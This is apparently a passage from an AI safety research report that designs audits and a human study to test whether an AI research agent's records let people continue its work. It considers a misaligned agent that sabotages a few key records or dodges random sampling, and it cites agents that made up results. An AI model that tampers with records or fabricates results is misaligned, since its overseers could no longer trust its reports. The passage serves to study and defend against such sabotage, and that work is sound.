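These figures assume that a check always recognises a misleading record. If a check recognises one only half the time, the 95% falls to about 78%. Reading 59 records at half an hour each takes about 30 hours, and rerunning the methods takes another 30 hours on one GPU.

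An agent carrying out deliberate sabotage would probably tamper with only a few important records. A random sample is a good way to estimate how common misleading records are, but a poor way to find those few. The team should first check every record that its next experiment depends on. If the best method builds on 20 earlier ones, checking all 21 is less work than checking the random sample, and it covers the records most likely to do damage. The team can then draw a random sample from the rest, but only after the agent has finished writing, so that the agent can't know which records to keep accurate.

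### Testing whether people could continue

The best way to find out whether a record is sufficient is to have people use it. As long as the participants can't contact the agent during the test, a developer could run this test while the agent is still in service, so that the agent can improve the record afterwards.

Suppose 48 researchers take part for a week. All have trained language models, but none has worked on the project. Everyone gets the original model, the agent's trained model, the test with its scoring program, the claimed result and the same computing budget. A randomly chosen half also get the rest of the record, including the write-ups, training code, data, logs and notes on failures. Participants may use older AI systems that the developer would still trust after a withdrawal. Someone has to supervise their AI use, since many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies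 used AI when they weren't supposed to.

The participants first try to reproduce the result from the original model. The developer decides in advance what counts as success, such as a three-run average within the range of the agent's own repeated runs. The developer then compares the share of people who succeed in each group, and the hours and computing they needed.

Next, they look for a planted flaw in a second project, because a flaw in the first would interfere with reproducing its result. The developer puts a realistic mistake, such as the scoring program that rewards rudeness, into half of the copies and leaves the other half clean. It measures how many people find the flaw, how long they take and how many report a serious flaw in a clean copy. Without the clean copies, someone who distrusted everything would get a perfect score. The group with the full record might do worse if a confident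 write-up discourages people from examining the test.

Finally, everyone plans the next experiment for the first project. Experts who don't know which group a plan came from rate the plans, and the developer runs the best few from each group. Since ratings of plans are subjective, the participants also estimate the chance of success for ten follow-up experiments that the developer has already run and kept secret. The developer scores these estimates with

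$$B = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated probability that experiment $i$ works, and $o_i$ is 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, while someone who gives 80% to every experiment that worked and 20% to every one that failed scores 0.04. If the group with the record scores much lower, they have probably learned something from it about why the method works.

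With 24 people in each group, the test can detect only large effects. If 70% of the people with the record reproduce the result, compared with 30% of those without it, the test has about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 70% and 50%, the developer needs about 93 people in each group to have the same chance. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 48 people working 40 hours each would cost $288,000 plus computing, which a large AI company could easily afford.

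The developer also has to look at the absolute success rates. If 40% of people succeed with the record and 10% without it, the record helps, but most of its readers still can't take over. Even a good result wouldn't prove that the record is truthful, because people who find a flaw the developer thought of may still miss one that a misaligned agent designed.

No published study seems to have tested people on all three tasks. The reproduction test by Liu and colleagues is close to the first task, and its AI judge didn't know which record each agent had used. But the readers were AI agents, and some of them also cheated by making up results, in two runs with the ordinary paper and code and in one with the more detailed artifact. A developer running the test with people should therefore check their outputs as well.

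*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar experiment with planted errors. The researchers took 50 claims from each of three AI research agents, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and tested whether AI auditors could detect the changes. They repeated the test with five different selections of altered claims. In one case, the auditors detected inflated scores for rare categories only seven times out of nine. The project's scientists also used the auditors to clarify experimental details and reproduce results. After a withdrawal, people could use auditors this way only if they still trusted some capable AI.

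The closest match to the third task is only an idea for future research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the logs of completed research projects and comparing how well agents and people continue the work. In another proposal, an agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. A developer could instead have people make the predictions, and keep rewriting the studies until people predicted the conclusions well.
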